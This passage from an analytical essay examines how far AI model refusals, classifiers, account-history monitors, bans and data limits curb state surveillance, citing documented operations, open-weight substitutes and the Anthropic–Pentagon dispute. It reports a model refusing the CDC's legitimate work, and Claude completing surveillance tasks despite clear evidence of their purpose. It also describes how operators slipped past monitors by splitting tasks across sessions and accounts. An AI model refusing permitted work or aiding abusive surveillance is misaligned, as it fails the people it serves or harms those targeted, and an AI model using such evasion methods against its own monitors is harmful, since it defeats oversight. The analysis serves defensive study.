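Several of the operations Anthropic found made little attempt to hide what they were doing, unlike the users the theory describes. The religious-affairs desk told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult". It also used a template to request leverage over each person. The Chinese briefing service told Claude to act as a senior public-opinion analyst working for the government, and some of the resulting documents recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. In the "stability maintenance"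 cases, reports described major human rights organisations as hostile forces.

In these cases, Claude had evidence of the purpose in the conversation and did much of the work anyway. The failure was therefore mostly one of judgement, which developers can improve without solving the mosaic problem. This seems to me the most important qualification to the pessimistic argument. The documented services were not discreet, at least in the work that Anthropic found, though the requests of a perfectly discreet service might all look innocent.

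Employees had practical reasons not to hide the purpose of their work from the model. A superior expects a report with the office's format, headings and terminology, and an employee who removes these before using a model has to put them back afterwards. The data often reveal the purpose too, as with a list of citizens who may file complaints, sorted by what the police should do about each one.

An invented example shows how much such clues can help. Suppose a developer receives a million requests for timelines about named people, and 100 of these come from security services investigating critics. If nothing distinguishes those 100 from the rest, the developer would have to refuse 60% of all requests, or 600,000, to stop 60 of the 100 on average. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 include a template with a heading for ways to put pressure on the person, and that only 20 of the other requests do.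 The developer could then stop those 60 by refusing every request with such a heading, and would refuse only 20 others.

Those 20 might be important, though. They could be reporters or human rights researchers who are studying a leaked police template and need a translation of the exact words that make the request look suspicious. Security services could also learn to leave out the heading, which would be somewhat less convenient for them but would remove the clue the developer relies on.

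### Whether seeing the whole project helps

People, like models, have difficulty recognising a project's purpose when they see only part of it. Anthropic compares the problem with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research, and according to its former deputy director, some learned the real purpose only after a promotion. Some officials and soldiers have refused to take part in oppression, and the hope that AI models will do the same depends on whether they can recognise it.

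Newer models have more opportunity to recognise how the parts of a surveillance task fit together. An agent may work through a whole folder of documents, keep notes between sessions and write the final report, so it can find connections that a model answering one question would miss. An agent saves the most labour when it is told the goal and can plan the work, so an operator who hides the goal has to plan the work and assemble the results without the agent's help.

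Some operators risk exposure by telling the model their purpose. A user whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a file of standing instructions in hundreds of sessions. The file described a "coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, which included personal profiles of journalists and members of the European Parliament. A weapons group in Yemen was more careful. It gave several copies of Claude separate roles and spread its work over many sessions so that none would reveal the full purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

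*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that context helps. It tested whether software could sort workplace requests to an agent into four categories, including requests outside the agent's job. The average F1 score across the categories was 45% when the software had the agent's raw settings as context, and 79% when it had an organised description of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks and limits. For requests outside the agent's job, the score rose from 8% to 76%.

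That is a large improvement, but it measures only whether a request fits the employer's stated purpose, not whether that purpose is acceptable. If a security bureau honestly described its agent's job as monitoring dissidents, a request for a file on a dissident would fit. If the bureau described the agent as a university research assistant, the software would check requests against a false purpose. This context is most useful when an honest organisation has a dishonest employee, such as a bank clerk who uses the bank's agent to look up an ex-partner.

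A model also has to act on what it recognises. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) studied agents that can pass on information about the people whose data they handle, such as an employer's staff. Some models seemed not to recognise this as surveillance. Others treated surveillance as harmful but still passed on the information. Showing this second group more of the project would not change that, because they need to be trained to stop.

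Even an agent with access to an entire project has only what the user put there. It can't tell whether the user has another project elsewhere or whether a colleague will add the missing names by hand. A developer that tracks an account's requests over time can find some of these connections, but not those made only in the user's office.

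## Which users do refusals not reach?

A developer can refuse a request, or notice a pattern across many requests, only while it controls the model or can see how people use it. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model runs it on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. A government may buy a closed model under a contract that permits work that would get an ordinary customer banned, and run it on classified systems that the developer can't inspect. Security services can do either, and they can act on the results more easily than a stalker or a newspaper can.

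### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers train open-weight models to refuse some requests too, but anyone who has the parameters can undo this with further training, and nobody can cut off their access by closing an account. If such a user can easily switch to an open-weight model when a closed one refuses, they lose only the difference in quality between the two. Anthropic's September 2026 tests of intelligence tasks give some idea of that difference because they included two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2.

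| | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37.0 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Home area from tweets: median error | 20.1 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |

For GLM 5.2, Anthropic gives a figure only for the tweets. Its median error was 31.0 km, almost the same as Sonnet 5's.

On photographs, K3's median error is ten times Mythos Preview's, but K3 places about seven photographs within a kilometre for every ten that Mythos Preview does. An office that wants to know which city each picture shows would therefore lose a lot by switching to K3, while one that needs only a few exact locations would lose less. On the tweets, the extra 6 km would rarely matter, because even a 20 km error is too large for finding a home.

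K3 was also the open-weight model that did about as well as the leading models at linking accounts, except on the hard tasks, where the invented protesters were more careful. It matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting people into targets, associates and background. A refusal by the best closed model therefore protects people who are already careful the most, and does very little to protect a protester who uses the same nickname on every platform.

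The formula for the effect of refusals changes only slightly here. M is still the work done with a model that never refuses and B the work done without any language model, but a user who can switch immediately and at no cost gets O, the work done with an open model, in place of R:

effect of refusals = (M − O) / (M − B).

Suppose an office has 1,000 photographs, and its analysts could place 50 of them (an invented number) within a kilometre without a model. At the rates in the table, they would place 237 with Mythos Preview and 167 with K3. If Mythos Preview refuses and the office uses K3 instead, it loses 70 of the 187 locations Mythos Preview would have added, or about 37% of the uplift. On the easier account-linking tasks, the same calculation gives a loss of roughly zero.

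It also gives roughly zero or less for refusals by Sonnet 5 in the three tests in the table, since K3 did about as well or better on every measure. Opus 5 placed 18.0% of the photographs within a kilometre, barely more than K3. The surveillance operations that Anthropic documented used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. An office that lost access to one of them could now probably locate people about as well with K3, though these tests don't cover the translation, report writing and programming that made up much of the operations' work.

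The measured gap between K3 and the Claude models may be too large or too small. K3 used the search tool for 57% of the Twitter users, while the Claude models used it for more than 99%, so part of K3's deficit may come from searching less. The gap could be wider without Anthropic's privacy restrictions, for instance if an operator let a model build up a file over many rounds.

Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up eventually. A refusal that delays surveillance by a year can protect the organisers of a march next week, but it does much less for someone whose old posts will still be online when an open-weight model becomes good enough to identify them.

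### Moving to another model

Some operators have already switched to open models. According to Axios, Jacob Klein said Anthropic had seen this happen after its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. The article doesn't give the number who switched or describe how well the switch worked for them, so it doesn't establish how much uplift they kept.

Axios follows this with the example of Mali, where it says the government "ultimately just deployed" its interception platform with other models. This implies that the ban forced a change, but by Anthropic's account, the platform used only local models, and Claude had just helped to build it. An intelligence service has good reasons to want local models anyway, since they keep the country's phone records away from a foreign company. The ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude, but the platform kept running and writing dossiers. Mali therefore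 shows that a system can outlast a ban, but it isn't good evidence that users who lose Claude can easily replace it.

The ban may still have had some effect. The software needs maintenance, for example when a phone company changes the format of its records, and the consultant now has to do that work with a different model or by hand. Anthropic's tests of drone software suggest that open models can be much worse at difficult engineering. Across nine settings in which a drone had to steer itself into a vehicle, code by Opus 5 hit the target on 20% of launches and code by K3 on 1.6%. On an easier task, dropping a payload on a stationary target, K3's code succeeded on 83% of flights and Opus 5's on nearly all. Building a phone-records database is a more familiar programming task than drone guidance, so the gap between the models is probably closer to the one on the payload task.

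The operators' behaviour also suggests that they valued the better model. Iranian security units violated Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves by using Claude, and two of the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases shared a commercial VPN connection. These offices were sending their targets' names to an American company that could read what they sent, report them and cut them off. They would have had little reason to take that risk if an open model had served them equally well. Some may have been careless, though, and K3 is newer than many of the models they could have chosen at the time.

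For a large office, the quality of the replacement model matters more than the time lost in switching to it. Suppose an office completes 20 cases a week with the best closed model, 16 with an open one and 4 with none, and that it spends two weeks setting up the open model, with no model in the meantime. Over a 50-week year, it completes 776 cases. It would have completed 1,000 with the closed model and 200 with no model, so losing the closed model removes 28% of the office's uplift. If the switch had been instant, the figure would have been 25%. By contrast, someone who wants to find one ex-partner may spend longer setting up an open model than the search would have taken by hand.

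Switching to a local model also hides an operation from the people who investigate misuse. Outsiders know about the religious-affairs desk and its templates because its staff used Claude. If they do the same work on their own servers now, no AI company will see it.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

An agency in a democracy may not need to hide, because it can ask the developer for a contract that permits the work, as the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) did with Anthropic. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

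US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The surveillance ban did not cover the billions of people whom a US agency would treat as foreign.

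During talks about a wider deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the ban on domestic surveillance. It argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The concern about over-collection should weaken as models become more reliable, but the legal argument becomes stronger as they become more capable, because they can get more out of data that an agency may already lawfully hold.

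The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered to consider exceptions, but officials would have to call it in real time to get one. If so, this is a serious practical problem, because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to respond. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

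The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Rejecting a ban on something does not prove an intention to do it, since a customer could reasonably object to a ban on illegal conduct if the supplier would then have a say in what it covers.

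Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that military contractors could not do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The court's order mentions OpenAI's agreement only in passing, citing a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was describing a rival's contract just after losing his own, so the memo is poor evidence of what the safeguard does. Hegseth's January instruction covers every AI supplier, which suggests that OpenAI and the others accepted the "any lawful use" clause in some form. They may also have negotiated technical safeguards or definitions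 that limit the clause in practice.

### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts have ruled on the designation, and they disagree. The California case concerned a law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive systems when an adversary might use them for sabotage or spying. On 27 August 2026 the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had not shown that the company met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon at first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update.

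The case in Washington concerned a 2018 procurement security law. In an April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, which it said Anthropic's refusal had prompted. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court upheld the designation on 25 September, with one of three judges dissenting. The majority held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

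Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

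Relations have not broken down completely. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic surveillance for the US government, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The court's account doesn't include the terms.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon may do so. It is a weaker reason to bar defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, including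 non-military work.

Neither ruling lets a supplier prevent domestic surveillance. If Anthropic refuses, the Pentagon can buy from a company that accepts its terms, so the effect of refusing again depends on how good the replacement is. Refusing can also be very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's decision exposes other US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Those companies may now be less willing to ask for similar restrictions, even if Anthropic eventually wins.

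### What a refusal can mean for an authorised customer

Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than it has over the public version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans therefore depended on the customer keeping its promise. If officials had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or from an insider who objected.

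Training is the only safeguard that keeps working without the developer's supervision. A model that has learned to decline requests to track a whole population will tend to decline them on a classified network too. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it, and they can reject one that refuses too much.

A customer can also ask for changes, as happened with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, so Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. That was sensible, because public health staff have to ask about dangerous diseases. An intelligence agency could ask for a similar change, and the developer would have to decide in advance, for the whole agency, which refusals to keep.

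Even a willing developer would find it hard to train a model to apply the ban. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so the same request could be permitted if it was about a person in Lagos and prohibited if it was about one in Chicago, and a username may not show where its owner is. The model also can't check whether a court has issued a warrant. Whether surveillance is "mass" depends on how many people are monitored in total, which doesn't have to appear in any single request.

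The government's best argument is that other people are better placed than a model to make these judgements. An authorised agency has lawyers, inspectors, courts and legislative committees, some of whom can see the classified facts. A model is given a few pages and might refuse to help find a kidnapper because the request resembles stalking. This is a strong reason to let an accountable agency do things that an anonymous customer may not. But it assumes that the overseers know how the agency uses the model, and that the law they enforce covers the harmful uses.

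### Data that an agency can buy

US law on location data shows why that assumption may fail. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not address agencies that buy similar records from a data broker, as any advertiser can. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't believe it needed a warrant to buy such records.

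Until recently, an agency could examine only a small part of such a purchase. Labelling 28 days of one person's movements by hand takes about 12 hours, so doing the same for a million phones would take 12 million hours, or a year's work for about 6,000 analysts. If a model did the labelling and analysts looked only at the people it flagged, most of that limit would disappear, even though the law and the data had not changed. Anthropic's legal argument seems strongest in cases like this.

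The example also shows how both sides could oppose "mass surveillance" and still disagree. If analysing the purchased records of a million Americans counts as illegal surveillance, as Parnell's statement might suggest, then a contract for "all lawful uses" already prohibits it and Anthropic's clause adds little. If it is legal, the contract permits it, and Anthropic's clause might be the only written rule against it. Under the "all lawful uses" wording, the government's lawyers decide whether it is legal, at least until a court or Congress settles the question.

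Anthropic and its critics could agree that elected legislators should make the rule. Anthropic calls on democracies to check whether laws written before AI still work when surveillance no longer needs much expert labour, and to update them if not. The two sides disagree about what should happen in the meantime. The government's supporters think a company should follow the current law and argue publicly for a better one. Anthropic thinks it may decline to supply a tool for a use that the law has not yet been updated to cover, as other businesses decline work they object to. This position would be harder to defend if Claude were the only capable model, because one company's decision would then bind the whole government. With several suppliers available, the government can still choose another, though it loses some quality or convenience.

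Public data raise the same problem. Privacy International, a British campaign group, cites reports that in early 2025 the US government used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts when deciding whose visas to cancel, in a programme known as "Catch and Revoke". The students' posts may have been public. It is also unclear whether a clause that protects "Americans" would cover people living in the US on a visa.

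### How Britain treats its agencies

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of very large collections of public and private data, and that their systems can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also finds that when the government does regulate AI, it exempts the agencies from many of the rules. The group suspects that most other countries' agencies also work with few restrictions.

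The study's evidence on use is indirect because, as its researchers acknowledge, they had to work from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and officials' public statements. These sources show that the government is investing in such technology. In July 2025, for example, it gave a fund for security-related start-ups another £330 million over four years. But the researchers can't establish how accurate any system is, how many people it covers or whether a commercial model has refused any request. More is publicly known about the daily work of one Chinese religious-affairs office than about any British agency's use of language models, because a company could read the Chinese office's prompts and published what it found.

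Intelligence agencies justify using AI mostly by the volume of material they have to process. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their services used it to summarise material, generate ideas, pick out key information from a "sea of data" and test whether their own operations would stay secret. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, which drew on consultations with the security services, police, companies and civil society groups, found that AI can quickly identify connections across separate datasets that human analysts would miss. It also warned that this use raises additional privacy and human rights questions. The benefit is plausible and could be large, since agencies also fail the public if they miss a bomb plot because nobody read the right message.

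British agencies have also argued that the rules on data slow them down. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws* relays a report that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 wanted weaker safeguards on bulk personal datasets because they felt the safeguards restricted their ability to train AI models. These datasets hold information about large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) considered a Home Office proposal for a "light-touch" regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament created such a regime in 2024.

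The amount of privacy people expect from one dataset is a poor guide to what it reveals when combined with others. Posts on a public forum and a directory of people's careers might each qualify for the lighter rules, but Lermen and colleagues used these two kinds of material, Hacker News comments and LinkedIn pages, to put names to hundreds of accounts. This is a reason to require an intelligence agency to follow a demanding procedure even for a dataset that any company can download, though the requirement does seem odd.

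## What could limit misuse beyond refusals, and at what cost?

Several measures can limit misuse without any help from a model. Rules can restrict which datasets an agency may hold. A developer can screen each request with separate software, monitor an account's activity over months, and ban its owner. Platforms and legislatures can make the data harder to get. Once an operation comes to light, someone can warn the people it targeted. Each measure would have caught some of the operators in the documented cases, but each also burdens innocent people, especially those whose honest work involves finding out about others.

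### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the developer's system blocks the exchange or passes it to an investigator. Users can't argue with a classifier as they can with the model, and the developer can replace it without retraining the model.

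In September 2026 Anthropic announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but it announced nothing equivalent in its chapter on surveillance. After the surveillance cases, the company built detections around the habits of the operators it had caught and said it would use the findings to develop new safeguards. Weapons are easier to screen for because few people have an ordinary reason to ask about missile guidance, while many have a reason to ask for a timeline of someone's career.

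A surveillance classifier could still have detected some of this misuse. The religious-affairs desk's templates used a term from the Chinese Communist Party's United Front Work Department for leverage over a person. In one "stability maintenance" case, a single prompt produced a report that assigned named people to categories of police action. The model's refusal training had failed, but a classifier that read the answer could have caught it, because a list of citizens to intercept, summon and watch is recognisable even when the prompt looks innocent. The classifier would probably have missed the Malian consultant, because most of that work was software design, though the request to remove the warrant check was the best clue.

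Brown and colleagues, whose BSD benchmark measured how much users gain by dividing a forbidden question into parts, also tested how well a classifier spots those parts. They report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety filter, scored 0.71 on prompts that try to trick a model into answering and 0.60 on the parts of divided questions. Its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76 after further training on examples from the same attacks, an advantage that a real developer would rarely have.

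Screening can also block people who do similar work for good reasons. An insurer's fraud examiner may ask for a claimant's debts, relatives and recent travel, which is close to what the religious-affairs desk wanted to know about a cardinal. No public study appears to have measured how often models or classifiers turn away journalists, human rights investigators or fraud examiners. The best-documented case of over-refusal still involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic adapted Claude for the agency, which is large enough to negotiate with the company in a way a freelance reporter can't.

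Some evidence suggests that the problem is manageable. Anthropic found that its recent models rarely refuse harmless requests, and Brown and colleagues found that two older Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a well-known test about hazardous subjects. But those were exam questions that did not involve private individuals. The average refusal rate for harmless requests could also be low even if models often refuse investigators, because investigators send so few of those requests.

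### Judging an account by its history

A developer that keeps a record of each account's requests can check whether the requests together reveal something that no single one does. One of the "stability maintenance" operators worked with Claude over many sessions without any intervention, so the developer would have had many requests to check.

The simplest way to monitor a user across requests is to read the last few dozen together. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of a user's requests were harmful but failed when innocent ones greatly outnumbered them, because the harmful requests were no longer among the most recent. They therefore designed a "buffer", in which a filter scores each request as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system blocks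 the account.

They tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. With the specially trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because the larger model was better at identifying how the requests fitted together. Both models date from 2024, so a developer could expect better results now. The check also takes fairly little compute, since it adds one call to a model.

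False alarms still rose significantly for every classifier in the study when harmful users had diluted their history with enough innocent requests. Some real operators do this without meaning to. The Kenyan propagandist whom Anthropic banned also used the same methods to promote retail brands. Of nine accounts that Anthropic linked to a group building a drone swarm in Russia, eight contained only ordinary freelance work.

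The BSD tests covered biology and computer security. A monitor for detecting surveillance would need to know what to look for, and Pundyk and colleagues suggest a combination of four activities: monitoring social media, working out where people are, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. The operation against Uyghurs in Syria included all four. The commercial profiling platform for the Gulf included at least three, but there is no clear sign that it profiled vulnerabilities.

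A human rights investigator documenting a massacre may also have three of the four, because the work involves following local channels, locating videos and noting which faction each witness supports. Vulnerability profiling most clearly separates the recruiter from the investigator, so a monitor should probably give it the most weight. A monitor weighted this way would be less likely to catch the profiling platform.

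All of this assumes that the model's developer knows which requests come from the same user. The Iranian developer of spying tools had free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with one member. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a defender with tens of thousands of users and a cyberattacker who opens as many accounts as they like and gives each one a harmless-looking part of the job. Monitors generally do well when the evidence is in one agent's context, and the paper concludes that they can also catch attacks spread across accounts if they carry information from one request to the next. The parts of malicious software have to fit together in the end, which may help a monitor connect them. Twenty translations about one dissident are harder to connect if she is famous and thousands of other people are asking about her.

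### A detector applied to a million accounts

Even a good detector has trouble finding something rare. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to people carrying out abusive surveillance, and a detector flags 80 of those 100. The number of innocent people it flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
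| 25% | 249,975 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

An AUC of 0.86 implies roughly the figures in the first row if the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, tightening the detector until it flagged only one in a thousand innocent accounts would reduce the number of operators caught from 80 of the 100 to about 6.

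However, the first row is too pessimistic for a real service, because the harmless users in the BSD study were also asking about hazardous subjects, which made them hard to distinguish from the harmful ones. Most of a developer's customers want help with recipes, essays and spreadsheets, and a surveillance detector should rarely flag them as secret police.

The detector wrongly flags some kinds of users more often than others. Suppose 5,000 of the million accounts belong to journalists, human rights investigators and fraud examiners, and the detector flags 10% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else.

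- It flags 80 operators.
- It flags 500 of the 5,000 investigators.
- It flags 497 of the other 994,900 innocent users.

Investigators hold 0.5% of the accounts but receive half of the false alarms. Reviewing the 1,077 flagged accounts at 20 minutes each would take one person 359 hours, or about nine working weeks. If reviewers clear 95% of the innocent users who were flagged, about 50 innocent people still lose their accounts, about 25 of them investigators. The number of investigators affected would probably be higher, because the activity that triggered the detector is likely to mislead reviewers too.

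A developer can reduce the harm by responding less drastically, such as by asking a flagged user about their work or pausing one kind of request while someone looks into it. A reporter can answer such a question in a few minutes. A security officer could also answer with a cover story, but investigators could then check it.

### Monitoring as surveillance of users

To run the buffer, a developer has to keep a file of the 30 most suspicious requests each customer has ever made. In the example above, staff would open the files of 997 innocent people. A reporter's file might include extracts from a leak, with details that identify the source. A developer could have software read the requests first and quickly delete low-scoring ones, but a person would still have to read the flagged ones.

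What the company does next can matter even more. Common Dreams, an American news site, reports that Anthropic told police a user "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The user had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive in his sights. Anthropic did not give the police the transcripts, so they could not judge how serious the threat was. The man was never arrested or charged, and later said he had been joking about buying a gun. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had some sympathy for the company because it could face significant liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed.

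A threat to kill is about the strongest reason a company could have for calling the police. A suspicion that someone is compiling a file on an official is a much weaker reason, and in some countries reporting the user could expose them to retaliation from that official. Anthropic says it shares intelligence on surveillance operations with authorities "as appropriate". It doesn't explain in its published cases how it decides which authorities to tell, or whether a user wrongly reported would ever find out.

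Checking identities would make it harder to open new accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers may want stronger checks on identity or payment, citing the rules that require banks to verify their customers. Such checks would probably have hindered the Iranian developer with 16 free organisations, and they might deter a stalker who doesn't want a record of the search. They would do less against a security ministry, because a government can issue its officers convincing passports.

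Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses someone else's access. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers stole a company's AI access keys and used one for about three weeks. Identity checks would have pointed to the company, not the attackers.

Identity checks would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an exile translating testimony about the police in their home country, or an employee who wants to understand a document before leaking it. The database of users' identities would also be a valuable target for theft.

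Developers may not yet be able to run reliable checks on this scale. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to aspicts, in *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company disabled both models for everyone, arguing that it could not reliably verify nationality or restrict access selectively at scale. Verifying that someone is a journalist would be even harder, because passports don't state a person's profession.

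### What bans ended

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it described. The effect depended mainly on what the operator had already finished.

The commercial profiling platform is the clearest success, because Anthropic found it while it was still a pilot, before any sign that its later stages had been used on real people. Anthropic also gave partners who track surveillance vendors indicators, which are technical and behavioural traces that help others recognise an operator. But S2T, the vendor Anthropic connects with the platform, had been offering similar services since at least 2023, so the ban probably removed one component and left the business intact.

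In Mali, the ban ended only the consultant's use of Claude for design and programming. Anthropic closed 16 accounts tied to the two Iranian units, but at least one tool, the fake prayer-times extension, was already in use. A weapons group in Yemen had built simulation software that did not depend on Claude, so the group could continue part of its work after losing access.

If the religious-affairs desk completed 2,000 files a month, detecting and banning it after one month instead of six would have prevented up to 10,000 files, minus any it later produced with another model. But someone who needs two months to build a platform loses very little if banned in the third. Developers should therefore put the most effort into detecting tool-building early, although its purpose is also the hardest to recognise.

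Banning one account rarely removes an operator, so investigators look for the operator's other accounts. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to find a second group of accounts belonging to the Chinese briefing service. In two of the "stability maintenance" cases, it found the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. A shared exit point is useful as one clue among several but weak evidence by itself, because thousands of unrelated customers may use it, and some could be dissidents hiding from the same police.

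Sharing tips between companies prevents some operators from moving to a competitor, as when OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan propagandist. The two companies could act together because each controlled its own service. The developer of an open-weight model can't act on a tip if the model runs on a ministry's servers. Jacob Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to open-weight models.

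Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly identifies a human rights group as a front for a foreign government and its partners rely on that judgement, the group could lose access to every major model within a week. The companies would need to share how confident they are along with the indicators, and give the group a way to appeal.

### Keeping the data out of reach

A model can't analyse posts and records that an operator never obtains. Platforms, phone companies and legislatures control most of the supply of this material, while developers can limit only how much of it passes through their models.

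Developers can impose rate limits, which restrict how much a user can process in an hour or a day. Brown and colleagues note that speed can itself be a form of uplift, since someone with slow hardware gains a great deal from a developer's fast servers even if both run the same model. Slowing an account down therefore removes some of its benefit. The trouble is that honest document work often involves more text than abusive work does:

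- The Chinese briefing service processed about 30 articles on a busy day. At 800 words each, that is 24,000 words, which any office worker might paste into a model.
- The Iranian unit had 155,216 tweets. At 30 words each, they come to about 4.7 million words, if the unit put them all through Claude.
- A leak of 100,000 documents, like the one from the tanker company, contains 50 million words at 500 words each.

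A rate limit low enough to stop the Iranian analysis would also stop the newspaper long before it finished, and no plausible limit would affect the briefing service. Rate limits make more sense for new and free accounts, where they would have slowed the developer with 16 organisations.

Platforms can limit scraping, the automated copying of large numbers of pages or posts. Such limits would have affected more of the documented operations than any limit on the model. The China-based operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria used separate software to extract messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups. The exile network linked to the People's Mojahedin scraped over 500 channels, and the Iranian browser extension collected identities from major social networks. In another case, an Iranian operator analysed an export from a private Telegram group with 244 members.

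Spies whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage linked their own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in bulk. Messaging services could warn users more prominently when a new device joins their account, slow down bulk exports, and tell a group when someone exports its messages. A determined operator could still photograph a screen or copy messages by hand, but that would restore some of the labour that once protected people.

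Limits on scraping also hinder investigators, who archive videos of possible war crimes before the platform or the person who posted them takes them down, and academics, who need large samples to study propaganda. A platform can exempt approved researchers, but it then decides who may study it and may exclude its critics.

Location data is the easiest part of the supply to restrict by law, because companies sell much of it openly. A US law passed in 2024 forbids data brokers to sell Americans' precise location data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a buyer in another country could still pass the data on. The House of Representatives also passed a bill that year to stop US agencies from buying such records without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it.

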